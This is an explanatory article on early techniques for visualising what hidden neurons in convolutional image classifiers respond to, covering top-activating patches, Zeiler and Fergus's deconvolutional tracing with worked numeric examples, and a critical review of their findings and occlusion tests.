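# Seeing what hidden neurons detect: early visualisation methods for convolutional networks

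## What does a neuron in a convolutional network compute, and why can it not simply be looked at?

A convolutional neural network is a program that recognises what is in an image by passing it through a stack of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers from the layer below. The bottom layer takes in pixels, and the top layer outputs a probability for each category the network was trained to recognise, such as "keyboard" or "Pomeranian". Programmers choose the kind of arithmetic, but the numbers that govern it come from training on labelled images, so nobody knows in advance what the layers in between, called hidden layers, will respond to. From 2009 onwards, and especially between 2013 and 2017, researchers developed methods that turn a hidden layer's activity back into a picture, so that people can see what its parts detect.

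Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, trace the design of convolutional networks from Hubel and Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex, through Fukushima's Neocognitron, to LeNet, which LeCun proposed in 1998 for reading handwriting. Interest surged in 2012 with AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. In that year's ImageNet contest, which tested how well programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. It was unclear why AlexNet did so well. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, argued that without understanding why such networks work, people can only build better ones by trial and error.

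### From pixels to an activation

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. The basic element of the network is the neuron, or unit. It multiplies each of its inputs x by a weight w, adds up the products and a constant b (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed function F:

h = F(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

The result h is the neuron's activation. In AlexNet and most of its successors, F is the ReLU, max(x, 0), which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

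In a convolutional layer a neuron takes its inputs from a small patch only, and neurons at different positions share one set of weights, called a filter. Here is a patch of 4 × 4 pixels and a filter of 3 × 3 weights:

```
patch            filter

1  1  1  5       -1  0  1
1  1  1  5       -1  0  1
1  1  5  5       -1  0  1
1  5  5  5
```

The filter subtracts the left column of whatever it covers from the right column, so the sum is large where the image gets brighter from left to right. The filter fits into the patch at four positions. At the top right it covers three 1s on its left side and three 5s on its right, which gives 15 − 3 = 12. The sum is 4 at the top left and 8 at each of the two lower positions. Adding a bias of −6 gives −2 at the top left, 6 at the top right and 2 at each lower position, and the ReLU turns the −2 into 0.

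Sliding a filter across the image in this way is called convolution, and the grid of activations that one filter produces is its feature map, or channel. Many layers then apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood of the map. Here the neighbourhood is the whole 2 × 2 grid, so the output is a single 6, which indicates that there is an edge but not exactly where it is.

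Because its weights are shared, a convolutional network does not have to learn to detect an edge separately at each position in the image. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, shows the effect with two small networks trained to tell plus signs from circles near the centre of an image. When tested on shapes near the corners, where no training shapes had appeared, the convolutional network classified all of them correctly. The other network, which has a separate weight for each pixel, classified 73.3% correctly.

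A layer has many filters, and the next layer combines their maps. Suppose the example has a second filter, the same as the first but turned so that it responds where the image gets brighter from top to bottom. With the same bias, it gives 2 on this patch after pooling. Suppose a neuron in the second layer then takes the 6 and the 2 as inputs, with a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −7. Its activation is 6 + 2 − 7 = 1. On an upright edge of the same contrast, its inputs would be 6 and 0, so the sum would be −1 and the ReLU would return 0. A level edge also gives 0, so the neuron detects slanted edges.

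### Which pixels a neuron depends on

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the input that can affect it. The field is 3 × 3 pixels for the first-layer neurons above and the full 4 × 4 for the slanted-edge neuron. It grows with depth: two stacked layers of 3 × 3 filters cover as much of the image as one layer of 5 × 5 filters, and pooling widens the field even faster. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) report in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that, in a network of AlexNet's design, a neuron after the fifth and last convolutional layer has a receptive field of 195 × 195 pixels, out of an input of 227 × 227.

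Being inside the receptive field does not mean that a pixel matters much. The usual measure of its influence is the gradient: how much the activation would change, per unit of change in that pixel, if the pixel changed very slightly. In the example, raising the top-right pixel from 5 to 6 raises the pooled activation from 6 to 7, so the gradient there is 1. For the pooled activation of the first filter, the gradient at all sixteen pixels is:

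```
0  -1  0  1
0  -1  0  1
0  -1  0  1
0   0  0  0
```

This grid of gradients is the filter itself, placed at the position where its response was largest. Pixels outside that position have a gradient of zero, because changing them slightly does not change the maximum. On a different image, the maximum might occur at another position, and the grid would look different.

Backpropagation computes such gradients in networks of any depth. It starts at one number near the top of the network and works downwards, using the chain rule to multiply the rates of change of successive steps. Max pooling passes the whole gradient to the position that held the maximum, a ReLU passes it on only if the ReLU's input was positive, and a convolution multiplies it by the filter's weights. *Understanding How ConvNets See* (Guerzhoy, 2017) works through this by hand for a network with three inputs and one filter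 of two weights.

In training, backpropagation starts from the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are on labelled images. It finds the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight, and the training program shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. To study a finished network, researchers keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient of one neuron's output with respect to the pixels. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, do this by setting the starting gradient to 1 at the chosen neuron and 0 at all its neighbours, then running the ordinary backward pass from there.

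Using it, they found that pixels at the centre of a receptive field influence a neuron far more than those at the edge, because more paths connect them to the neuron. Take a single row of pixels and four layers of filters that are two wide, with every weight equal to 1 and no ReLU. Five pixels are connected to each neuron in the top layer, by 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths respectively, so the middle pixel has six times the influence of an outer one. As layers are added, the path counts approach a bell curve whose width grows only with the square root of the depth, while the width of the nominal field grows linearly. By their formula, twenty layers of 3 × 3 filters have a nominal field 41 pixels wide but a standard deviation of under 4 pixels. The derivation assumes idealised networks, but random weights with ReLUs gave nearly the same shape in their tests. In real networks, the effective field starts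 small and widens during training.

### Why the first layer's weights make a picture and the others do not

A first-layer filter multiplies pixels, so its weights can be displayed as pixels. Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 first-layer filters, each with 7 × 7 weights for each of the three colours, and each can be shown as a small colour image. This image also shows the input that excites the filter most, because among all patches of equal overall strength, the weighted sum is largest for the one with the same pattern as the weights. These images mostly show edges at various angles and pairs of opposed colours, and Birchfield notes that trained networks often learn similar filters whatever their task.

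Drawing the weights stops working one layer up. The slanted-edge neuron has the weights 1 and 1, which appear as two identical grey squares with no hint of a slant. These weights multiply the outputs of two other filters, so they can't be interpreted without knowing what those filters detect. Real layers have the same problem on a larger scale. In a lecture example from Krishna (2025), the first layer has 16 filters over 3 colour channels and the second has 20 filters over 16 channels, which makes 320 grey grids of 7 × 7 in the second layer. Krishna says they can be displayed but are "not that interesting".

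If the network had no ReLUs and no pooling, multiplying the weights of successive layers back to the pixels would give an exact picture for every neuron at every depth, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compute such products in *Visualizing Weights*, ignoring the non-linear steps, and find them useful in some cases. They also show that the products can mislead. Some neurons detect the boundary of an object by responding to a change from fine to coarse texture or from coarse to fine. The two cases cancel in the product, so the neuron appears indifferent to fine texture even though it depends heavily on it.

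Their main remedy is to find out by other means what the lower neurons respond to, and then use that knowledge to interpret the weights. For example, the weights of one neuron that responds to cars show that it looks for windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part. But this method requires a picture of what each lower neuron responds to, and the main difficulty is getting those pictures.

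### Showing the images that excite a neuron most

The simplest way to study a neuron without interpreting its weights is to find the inputs that activate it most. Girshick and colleagues did this in a paper mainly about locating objects in photographs, treating a single neuron as an object detector. They computed its activation on about 10 million candidate regions from held-out images, sorted the regions by activation, removed overlapping near-duplicates and displayed the top 16. They applied this method to the pooled output of the fifth convolutional layer, which consists of 256 feature maps of 6 × 6 activations each.

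Some neurons were easy to name, such as those for human faces, text, red blobs and shiny reflections. The regions that most activated another neuron included both dog faces and arrays of dots. Researchers now call a neuron that responds to several unrelated features polysemantic. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still lists polysemanticity as one of two main obstacles to interpreting a network from its weights.

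The method is reliable in one respect, since every picture it displays is a real image that produced the activation. It also shows the variety among those images, which an average would blur. But sixteen regions out of 10 million show only the strongest responses, and they reveal little about the weaker ones that a neuron gives most of the time. Researchers can look further down the list, and *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) counts this among the advantages of using real images.

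A more serious weakness is that a region does not show which of its parts excited the neuron. A field of 195 × 195 pixels covers about three quarters of the input's area, so it can contain an object, its shadow and the lawn behind it. If dogs in the collection usually stand on grass, the top regions for a grass neuron and a dog neuron may look much the same. Zeiler and Fergus found such a case in the fifth layer of their network, where the nine patches that most excited one feature map seemed to have little in common until their own method highlighted the grass in the background.

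### One response, or a general preference

Three families of methods go further than displaying patches. A deconvolutional network traces one activation back down through the layers to the pixels that produced it. Feature inversion rebuilds an input from all the activations of a layer, to show what information the layer has kept. Activation maximisation searches for an input that makes a chosen neuron as active as possible, without using existing photographs. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) groups inversion and maximisation together as ways of reconstructing an input. It also adds a group of methods that alter the image, for instance by covering part of it with a grey square, and record how the activations change.

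Some of these methods produce image-specific pictures, which show what in a particular photograph made a neuron respond. Others produce general pictures, which show what the neuron responds to most strongly, independent of any particular photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert call the image-specific work attribution and the general work feature visualisation, though they note that earlier papers had used "feature visualization" for both. Current research on language models still draws this distinction. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) separate graphs that describe why a model behaves as it does on a specific example from an analysis that holds for the model more broadly.

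For a first-layer filter, the two kinds of picture are nearly the same, because its response is the same weighted sum of pixels on every image that activates it. Deeper in the network they differ, because each ReLU and pooling step lets through different signals for different images. If a tracing from a photograph of a dog clearly shows the dog's eye, that doesn't establish that the neuron detects eyes, because the eye was already in the photograph.

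## How does a deconvolutional network trace one activation back to pixels?

A deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, takes one activation that a photograph has produced in a trained network and maps it back to pixels by applying the network's filters in reverse. Ideally, the resulting picture shows only the pattern in the photograph that excited the neuron. Earlier deconvnets were used to learn features from unlabelled photographs, and Zeiler and Fergus adapted them to trace activations in 2013.

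### From learning features to probing a network

A convolutional network computes feature maps from an image. In 2010 Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, in *Deconvolutional Networks*, described a network that works in the opposite direction and computes an image from feature maps. Wherever a map has a non-zero value, the network places a copy of that map's filter, scaled by the value, and it adds up all the copies. If y is the image, each z a feature map and each f a filter, then

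y = z₁ ∗ f₁ + z₂ ∗ f₂ + …

where ∗ stands for convolution. To analyse a photograph, a program has to find the maps that rebuild it. This is a deconvolution problem, like the sharpening of a blurred picture, and it is harder than running a convolutional network forwards. The maps contain more numbers than the image has pixels, so many different sets of maps would fit. The program therefore looks for the maps that minimise

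(λ/2) × (squared error of the rebuilt image) + (sum of the absolute values in all the maps)

The second term favours maps that are mostly zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Training alternates between improving the maps and improving the filters. Three-layer networks trained this way on scenes of fruit and vegetables or of cities learned filters for edges in the first layer, corners, curves and T-junctions in the second, and patterns such as boxes and parallel lines in the third.

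These networks had no pooling. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, added max pooling and recorded the position of every maximum, calling these records switches. A 2007 system by Ranzato, Huang and colleagues, described in *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Feature Hierarchies with Applications to Object Recognition*, had used a similar idea, keeping what was in an image separate from where it was. Their simplest test used small pictures of two crossing bars and four filters, one for each possible orientation of a bar. The system kept each filter's largest response and stored its position separately. To redraw the picture, it put each response back at its stored position, set all the others to zero and added up the corresponding copies of the filters. Zeiler (2014), in *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in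 Computer Vision*, acknowledges the similarity and presents the extension to many layers as the new step.

Using the stored switches, the 2011 network could rebuild a photograph from any of its four layers. To see what a feature map had learned, Zeiler and colleagues found its strongest activation in the training set and projected that activation alone back to the pixels. This procedure needs only filters and switches, which an ordinary convolutional network can also supply. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied it to a network trained to classify images, and later that year they made it the main tool of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*.

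Earlier deconvnets learned filters for rebuilding images, whereas a classifier learns filters for sorting photographs into categories, so there is no guarantee that a classifier's filters will also rebuild the input well.

### The procedure

Suppose someone wants to know what excited a particular neuron in a particular photograph. The steps are:

1. Run the photograph forwards through the network and store the switches at every max pooling step.
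2. Keep the chosen activation and set every other activation in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position that its switch records, and fill the other positions with zeros.
4. Rectify: apply a ReLU to the result.
5. Filter: apply the transposed versions of the layer's filters, which gives a reconstruction of the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the result is a grid of pixels. Where a layer has no pooling, skip step 3.

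Setting the layer's other activations to zero isolates the neuron, but it also removes everything that the neurons represent jointly. Zeiler and Fergus call this a general shortcoming of the method. The classifier's upper layers use many neurons at once, but a trace shows only one neuron's contribution.

Unpooling puts each maximum back in its original position and fills the other positions with zeros, because max pooling discarded the smaller values. Rectifying keeps the reconstruction plausible. Activations in the real network are never negative, so Zeiler and Fergus require the same of the reconstructed ones. This step can't recover the negative sums that the ReLU removed in the forward pass. Filtering sends each value back to the places it came from, in proportion to the weights.

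The network also has a contrast normalisation step, which rescales activations across the feature maps. The deconvnet leaves this step out when tracing back to pixels, so the relative strengths of different parts of a trace are only approximate.

### A worked example

A small example has a row of five pixels and a filter with two weights, −1 and 1, and no bias. The filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, so it responds where brightness increases from left to right. Max pooling then splits the outputs into pairs and keeps the larger value from each.

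```
input          0    2    5    1    4
responses         2    3   -4    3
after ReLU        2    3    0    3
pooled              3         3
switches        position 2, position 4
```

Both pooled values are 3, and the switches record that the first came from position 2 and the second from position 4. To trace the first pooled value, set the second to zero and go down:

```
pooled              3         0
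unpooled          0    3    0    0
rectified         0    3    0    0
filtered       0   -3    3    0    0
```

The last step multiplies the filter (−1, 1) by 3 and places the result, (−3, 3), at the second and third pixels, which the filter had covered. The trace is an upward step between those pixels, the pattern that produced the activation. On a grey background, it would appear as a dark pixel next to a bright one. The pixel values can be negative because the ReLU comes before the filtering, not after.

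The trace does not contain the original brightness. The second and third pixels were 2 and 5 in the input but are −3 and 3 in the trace. Adding 10 to every input pixel would leave the responses, the switches and the trace unchanged, because the filter only measures differences between pixels. The input (9, 2, 5, 0, 3) also gives the same trace, since it has the same step in the same place and the same pooled values.

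### Why a transpose is not an inverse

The filtering step has the name transposed convolution, which comes from writing a convolution as a matrix. The matrix C for the example has one row for each position of the filter and one column for each pixel. Multiplying it by the input gives the four responses. The transposed matrix Cᵀ has the rows and columns exchanged, so it turns four numbers into five:

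```
         C                         Cᵀ

-1   1   0   0   0          -1   0   0   0
 0  -1   1   0   0           1  -1   0   0
 0   0  -1   1   0           0   1  -1   0
 0   0   0  -1   1           0   0   1  -1
                             0   0   0   1
```

Multiplying Cᵀ by (0, 3, 0, 0) gives three times the second column of Cᵀ, which is (0, −3, 3, 0, 0), the trace above. Images work the same way once a program has unrolled their pixels into a single row. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) gives the matrix for a 3 × 3 filter on a 4 × 4 image. The matrix has 4 rows and 16 columns, so its transpose turns 4 responses into 16 pixel values.

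Fleuret explains in *Transposed convolutions* that a convolution computes the responses of filters, while a transposed convolution computes a weighted sum of copies of the filters. A program can get the same sum by adding zeros to both ends of the responses and sliding a reversed filter over them. In the example, sliding (1, −1) over (0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0) again gives (0, −3, 3, 0, 0). This is why Zeiler and Fergus describe the transposed filters as the original ones flipped vertically and horizontally.

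Despite the name "deconvolution", this operation does not undo the convolution. The PyTorch documentation for *ConvTranspose2d*, its routine for transposed convolution, warns that the routine does not compute a true inverse. Applying Cᵀ to the original responses, (2, 3, −4, 3), gives (−2, −1, 7, −7, 3), which is far from the input (0, 2, 5, 1, 4). Convolving this result again gives (1, 8, −14, 10), so the operation does not preserve the responses either.

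The transpose would preserve the responses only if the squared weights in each row of C added up to 1 and the entry-by-entry products of any two rows added up to 0. Here the squares add up to 2, and the products for neighbouring rows add up to −1 because the filter's positions overlap. There is no particular reason to expect a trained classifier's filters to meet these conditions. Zeiler and Fergus first wrote that the transposed filters "invert" the convolution, then changed this to "approximately invert" in the version published in 2014.

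In this small case, a more exact calculation is possible. If the first pixel is known to be 0, adding the responses in order recovers the others as 2, 5, 1 and 4. But an exact answer is less useful for tracing a single activation. Among all inputs whose responses are exactly 0, 3, 0 and 0, the one with the smallest values is (−1.8, −1.8, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2), which alters the first, fourth and fifth pixels even though the filter at position 2 never covered them. The transpose gets the size of the response wrong but keeps the trace inside the neuron's receptive field. As Dumoulin and Visin explain, the transposed matrix connects each response to exactly the inputs that the original matrix connected it to.

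The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that backpropagation through a convolution uses the same transposed matrix. The deconvnet differs from ordinary backpropagation mainly in how it handles the ReLU.

### What the switches contribute

Without the switches, the deconvolutional network could not determine where to place the step in the worked example. The first pooled value, 3, could have come from position 1 or position 2, so the trace could be either (−3, 3, 0, 0, 0) or (0, −3, 3, 0, 0). For example, changing the second pixel of the input from 2 to 3 makes the first two responses 3 and 2, which moves the first switch to position 1 but leaves the pooled values unchanged.

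One method that needs no switches divides the value equally between the positions. Each gets 1.5, and the trace becomes (−1.5, 0, 1.5, 0, 0), a gentler slope over three pixels. Another method always puts the value at the same position in each pooling region, which gives a sharp step that is often in the wrong place.

Zeiler and colleagues compared substitutes for the switches in their 2011 network by rebuilding images from the 25 strongest activations of a layer. The original switches gave sharp reconstructions. Dividing each value equally across its region blurred them, and putting it at the centre of the region made edges jitter. Pooling in that network also took the maximum across neighbouring feature maps, so a switch recorded which map contained the maximum as well as its position. When the researchers discarded both pieces of information, the reconstructed objects were severely deformed.

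The 2013 experiment with stochastic pooling provides similar evidence for a classifier. Stochastic pooling picks one activation from each pooling region at random, with stronger activations more likely to be picked. Zeiler and Fergus traced the third-layer activations for a photograph of a horse back to pixels. When they sampled positions using the network's own probabilities, the pictures looked much like those from max pooling, with small local distortions. When they gave every position in a region the same chance, almost all of the image's structure disappeared, especially when they did this in the lower layers.

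Much of a trace's resemblance to the photograph comes from the switches. The network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* has pooling after its first, second and fifth layers, and from the sizes of its maps it must store 342,880 switches for each photograph. The photograph enters the network as 150,528 numbers. Each switch only picks one of nine positions, and a trace uses only the switches on its own path, but together the switches record in detail where things were in the image.

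### Tracing through two layers

The slanted-edge neuron from the previous section shows how the steps combine. It adds the pooled outputs of an upright-edge filter and a level-edge filter, each with weight 1, and its activation on the 4 × 4 patch was 1.

Going down, the transposed weights send a signal of 1 to each of the two first-layer maps. The switch for the upright-edge filter records the top right position. For the level-edge filter, the two lower positions tie for the maximum, so suppose that the program recorded the left one. Unpooling puts a 1 at each of these positions, rectifying changes nothing, and filtering adds a copy of each filter at its place:

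```
patch                 trace

1  1  1  5             0  -1   0   1
1  1  1  5            -1  -2  -1   1
1  1  5  5             0  -1   0   1
1  5  5  5             1   1   1   0
```

The trace is dark towards the top left and bright along the right and bottom sides, which hints at the slanted edge that the weights alone did not show. It resembles the patch only roughly. For example, the bottom left pixel is dark in the patch but bright in the trace, because the copied filter has a positive weight there regardless of the image.

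Rectifying changes the trace when a neuron has negative weights. Suppose another second-layer neuron detects upright edges only, with a weight of 1 on the upright-edge filter, −1 on the level-edge filter and a bias of −3. On the same patch its activation is 6 − 2 − 3 = 1. The signals going down are 1 and −1, and the ReLU sets the −1 to zero, so the trace contains only the upright-edge filter. It doesn't show that the level part of the edge lowered the activation. A deconvnet therefore shows what raised an activation much better than what lowered it.

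Zeiler and Fergus also tried a rule that blocked the signal wherever the ReLU had output zero during the forward pass, but rejected it because the pictures were much less clear. Clarity is a reasonable basis for choosing a display, but a clearer picture does not necessarily show more accurately what the neuron computed.

### A reconstruction of one image

The 2010 deconvnets could generate new pictures. Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues drew random values for the feature maps, according to how often each feature had been active in training, and projected them down to pixels. The resulting picture, called a sample from the model, gives an idea of what the model has learned about images in general.

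Every trace starts from a photograph, because the classifier has no procedure for choosing activations and switches without one. For this reason, Zeiler and Fergus stress that a trace is not a sample from the classifier. The same activation of the same neuron gives a different picture when the switches differ, as happened in the one-dimensional example when a single pixel changed. Zeiler and Fergus describe the result as resembling a small piece of the original image, in which each structure appears more strongly the more it contributes to the activation.

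To get a broader view of what a feature map responds to, Zeiler and Fergus took its nine strongest activations across a set of photographs. They traced each activation separately, using the switches from its own photograph, and displayed the nine traces next to the patches they came from.

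## What did the first deconvolutional pictures show?

Zeiler and Fergus traced activations in their own modified version of AlexNet, which has eight layers and takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels as input. Layer 1 has 96 filters, layer 2 has 256, and layers 3 to 5 have 384, 384 and 256. Layers 6 and 7 have 4,096 neurons each and are fully connected, meaning that every neuron takes input from the whole layer below. Layer 8 outputs the category probabilities. They trained the network on 1.3 million photographs for 70 epochs, or passes through the training set, which took 12 days on one graphics card.

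When Zeiler and Fergus displayed the first-layer weights during training, they saw that a few filters dominated, so they set a limit on the size of each filter's weights and scaled down any filter that exceeded it.

### From corners to whole objects

Zeiler and Fergus picked feature maps at random from layers 2 to 5 for the main display, which showed nine traces and nine patches per map. The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images, which was not used to set the weights.

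The layer 2 maps responded to corners and to edges combined with particular colours. The layer 3 traces showed text and textures such as mesh patterns. Layer 4 was closer to the categories the network had learned, with maps for dog faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 had maps for whole objects in varied poses, including keyboards and dogs. The traces also exaggerated the parts that help identify an object, such as a dog's eyes and nose.

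The nine traces for a map usually looked more alike than the nine patches, most clearly for the layer 5 map that responded to grass in the background.

Zeiler and Fergus assigned all these labels by looking at the pictures. They did not count how many maps they could label or ask anyone else to try. The display also covers only a tiny fraction of each map's activations. A layer 5 map has 13 × 13 activations per photograph, or 8.45 million over the validation set, so the nine shown are about one in a million.

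Another of their experiments supports the general ordering of the layers without relying on anyone's interpretation of the pictures. They kept the trained weights fixed, cut the network off after a given layer and trained a simple classifier on that layer's activations to sort photographs from Caltech-256, a different collection of object images. Accuracy was 24.6% using layer 1, 46.0% using layer 3, 65.6% using layer 5 and 71.7% using layer 7. Higher layers therefore carry information closer to object categories. But the experiment measures whole layers, so it can't confirm that a particular map detects dog faces.

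### How features develop and how stable they are

Zeiler and Fergus also traced each map's strongest activation at eight points during training, from epoch 1 to epoch 64. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper layers took 40 to 50 epochs to develop, so they concluded that networks need to train until fully converged. Some of the pictures changed abruptly because a different photograph had come to produce the strongest activation, not necessarily because the weights had changed suddenly.

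The varied poses in layer 5 suggest that upper layers respond to an object wherever it is and however large it appears. To measure this, Zeiler and Fergus shifted, enlarged and rotated five photographs and recorded how much the activations changed. Small changes to the image had a large effect on layer 1 and a much smaller one on layer 7. The probability of the correct category was stable when they shifted or enlarged the image, but generally not when they rotated it, except for objects with rotational symmetry.

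A later, larger study found less stability. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gave AlexNet two differently shifted copies of each photograph. The top label was the same for both copies only 78.2% of the time. Zeiler and Fergus tested a slightly different network, but the result suggests that their five photographs were too few to show how stable such networks are when an image is shifted.

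### Finding faults in AlexNet

The best-known use of the pictures was to improve a network. Zeiler and Fergus trained their own copy of AlexNet and saw two problems in pictures of its first two layers.

The first problem was that the 11 × 11 pixel filters in layer 1 detected very fine or very broad patterns, but few in between. The second was that the layer 2 traces contained aliasing artefacts. Aliasing is a false pattern that appears when samples are too far apart to capture fine detail. Zhang compares it to wheels that seem to spin backwards in a film because the camera takes too few frames per second.

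Zeiler and Fergus blamed the aliasing on AlexNet's stride, which is the number of pixels that a filter moves between one position and the next. AlexNet's first-layer filters have a stride of 4. Suppose that a filter's responses along a row of pixels form a wave that repeats every 5 pixels:

```
every response   9  6  2  2  6  9  6  2  2  6  9  6  2  2  6  9  6  2  2  6  9
stride 4         9           6           2           2           6           9
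stride 2         9     2     6     6     2     9     2     6     6     2     9
```

With a stride of 4, the next layer receives 9, 6, 2, 2, 6, 9. This looks like a single wave 20 pixels long, four times its true length. With a stride of 2, the samples rise and fall four times over the row, as the original does.

Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to 7 × 7 and the stride to 2. The new first layer had more distinct filters and fewer "dead" ones, and the layer 2 traces no longer showed aliasing. The network also classified better. The usual measure is the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the correct category is not among the network's five most probable ones. On the validation set it fell from 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet to 16.5% for the new network. (AlexNet's contest score of 16.4% came from averaging five networks.)

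This is good evidence that looking inside a network can lead to a better one, but weaker evidence that the traces are accurate. The gap in the first-layer filters was visible in the weights, which can be displayed without a deconvnet. Only the aliasing was seen in traces, and the tracing may have caused some of it. Tracing back through a layer with a stride of 4 places copies of the filters 4 pixels apart, and Zhang notes that enlarging a grid without smoothing it leads to grid-like artefacts.

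It is also unclear which change reduced the error. The new network also had a stride of 2 in layer 2, and its layers 3 to 5 had connections that AlexNet lacked because Krizhevsky and colleagues had split their network across two graphics cards. Zeiler and Fergus did not report results for each change separately. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, 2014) compared networks of both kinds trained with the same procedure. The network with 11 × 11 filters and a stride of 4 had a top-5 error of 16.7%, against 13.7% for the one with 7 × 7 filters and a stride of 2. But the second network also had twice as many filters in layers 3 to 5, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the first layer either.

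Zhang tested the aliasing explanation more directly by adding slight blurs throughout AlexNet. Blurring the activations before sampling them prevents much of the aliasing. The network's top guess was correct 0.03 to 0.69 percentage points more often, depending on the blur, compared with a gain of 2.1 points from Zeiler and Fergus's redesign. The two remedies are not equivalent, because blurring removes fine detail that a smaller stride keeps, but much of the redesign's gain probably came from something other than reduced aliasing. One possible cause is that halving the stride applies each first-layer filter at about four times as many positions.

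The smaller filters probably did little to reduce aliasing. Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, argue that a network can learn the necessary blurring better with larger filters. When they added a fixed blur to the first layer of ResNet-50, a later network that also has 7 × 7 filters there, accuracy fell from 76.5% to at best 76.2%.

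Some of Zeiler and Fergus's other findings came from the trial and error they had hoped to replace. Adding filters to layers 3 to 5 lowered the top-5 error further, to 16.0%. In their copy of AlexNet, removing layers 3 and 4 raised the error from 18.1% to 22.1%, and removing layers 6 and 7 raised it to 22.4%. Removing all four raised it to 50.1%, and they concluded that the network's depth mattered more than any one part.

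Clarifai, the winner of the 2013 ImageNet classification contest, used the method to choose its network designs, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) lists Clarifai's error as 11.7%, compared with 14.8% for the best combination of networks in Zeiler and Fergus's paper. Clarifai's entry averaged several large networks, so the score alone isn't enough to tell how much the pictures contributed.

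### Covering parts of the image

To check the traces more directly, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and ran the network again at each position. They recorded the total activation of the layer 5 map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph, the probability of the correct category, and the most probable label. If a trace shows what excited the map, covering that part of the photograph should lower the map's activation.

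The first of three photographs was of a Pomeranian, and the trace showed the dog's face. Covering the face lowered both the map's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian". When the square hid the face but not a ball that was also in the photograph, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

In the other two photographs, the strongest map and the network's answer depended on different parts of the image. In a picture of a car, the strongest map responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct label, "car wheel", was most sensitive to the wheel. In a picture of an Afghan hound with other objects, the strongest map responded to faces, while the probability of the correct label depended on the dog. Tracing the strongest map may therefore not explain the network's answer.

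Zeiler and Fergus wrote that the test validated their other pictures too. The test does support the location of the traces in these three cases. The square covered every part of the photograph in turn, and activation fell specifically when it covered the region the trace had highlighted. But the test is weak evidence for the details inside that region, because a formless smudge over the Pomeranian's face would have passed equally well. Zeiler and Fergus also judged the match by eye. They tested only three of the layer's 256 maps, and the grass map was not one of them.

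Covering part of an image can also introduce errors. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that masking a small part of a photograph can make a convolutional network choose a wrong category whichever part is masked, apparently because the network responds to the mask. The mask's colour matters too, and in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), black masks often caused a network to label prairie grouse as black grouse. A fall in probability may therefore be due to the square itself as well as to what it hid. This is less of a worry for the Pomeranian, whose label stayed correct for most positions of the square.

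### Eyes and noses in five dogs

The last experiment asked whether the network treats the same part of different animals in the same way. Nothing in its design tells it that one dog's left eye corresponds to another's. Zeiler and Fergus took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each, such as the left eye. For each dog i they computed the change in a layer's activations,

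εᵢ = xᵢ − x̃ᵢ

where xᵢ is the list of activations for the original photograph and x̃ᵢ the list for the covered one. They then compared the signs of the changes for each pair of dogs and measured how often the signs differed. If covering the left eye lowers the same neurons and raises the same neurons in every dog, the score is 0. For comparison, they covered random parts of the dogs.

| Part covered | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
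|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, covering an eye changed the activations more consistently than covering a random part. The result for the nose was less clear, and in layer 7 the difference almost disappeared. Zeiler and Fergus suggested that the upper layers might be distinguishing between breeds, which would make their response differ from dog to dog.

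Unlike the grey-square test, this one gives a number and a baseline. But it does not use the deconvnet, so it can't show whether any trace is accurate. Position may also explain part of the gap. Layer 5 preserves roughly where things are in the image, and the left eyes may be in similar places in photographs of dogs facing the camera. Covering them would then affect the same neurons even if those neurons did not detect eyes. This is hard to rule out with only five dogs. Zeiler and Fergus left the experiment out of the version published in 2014.

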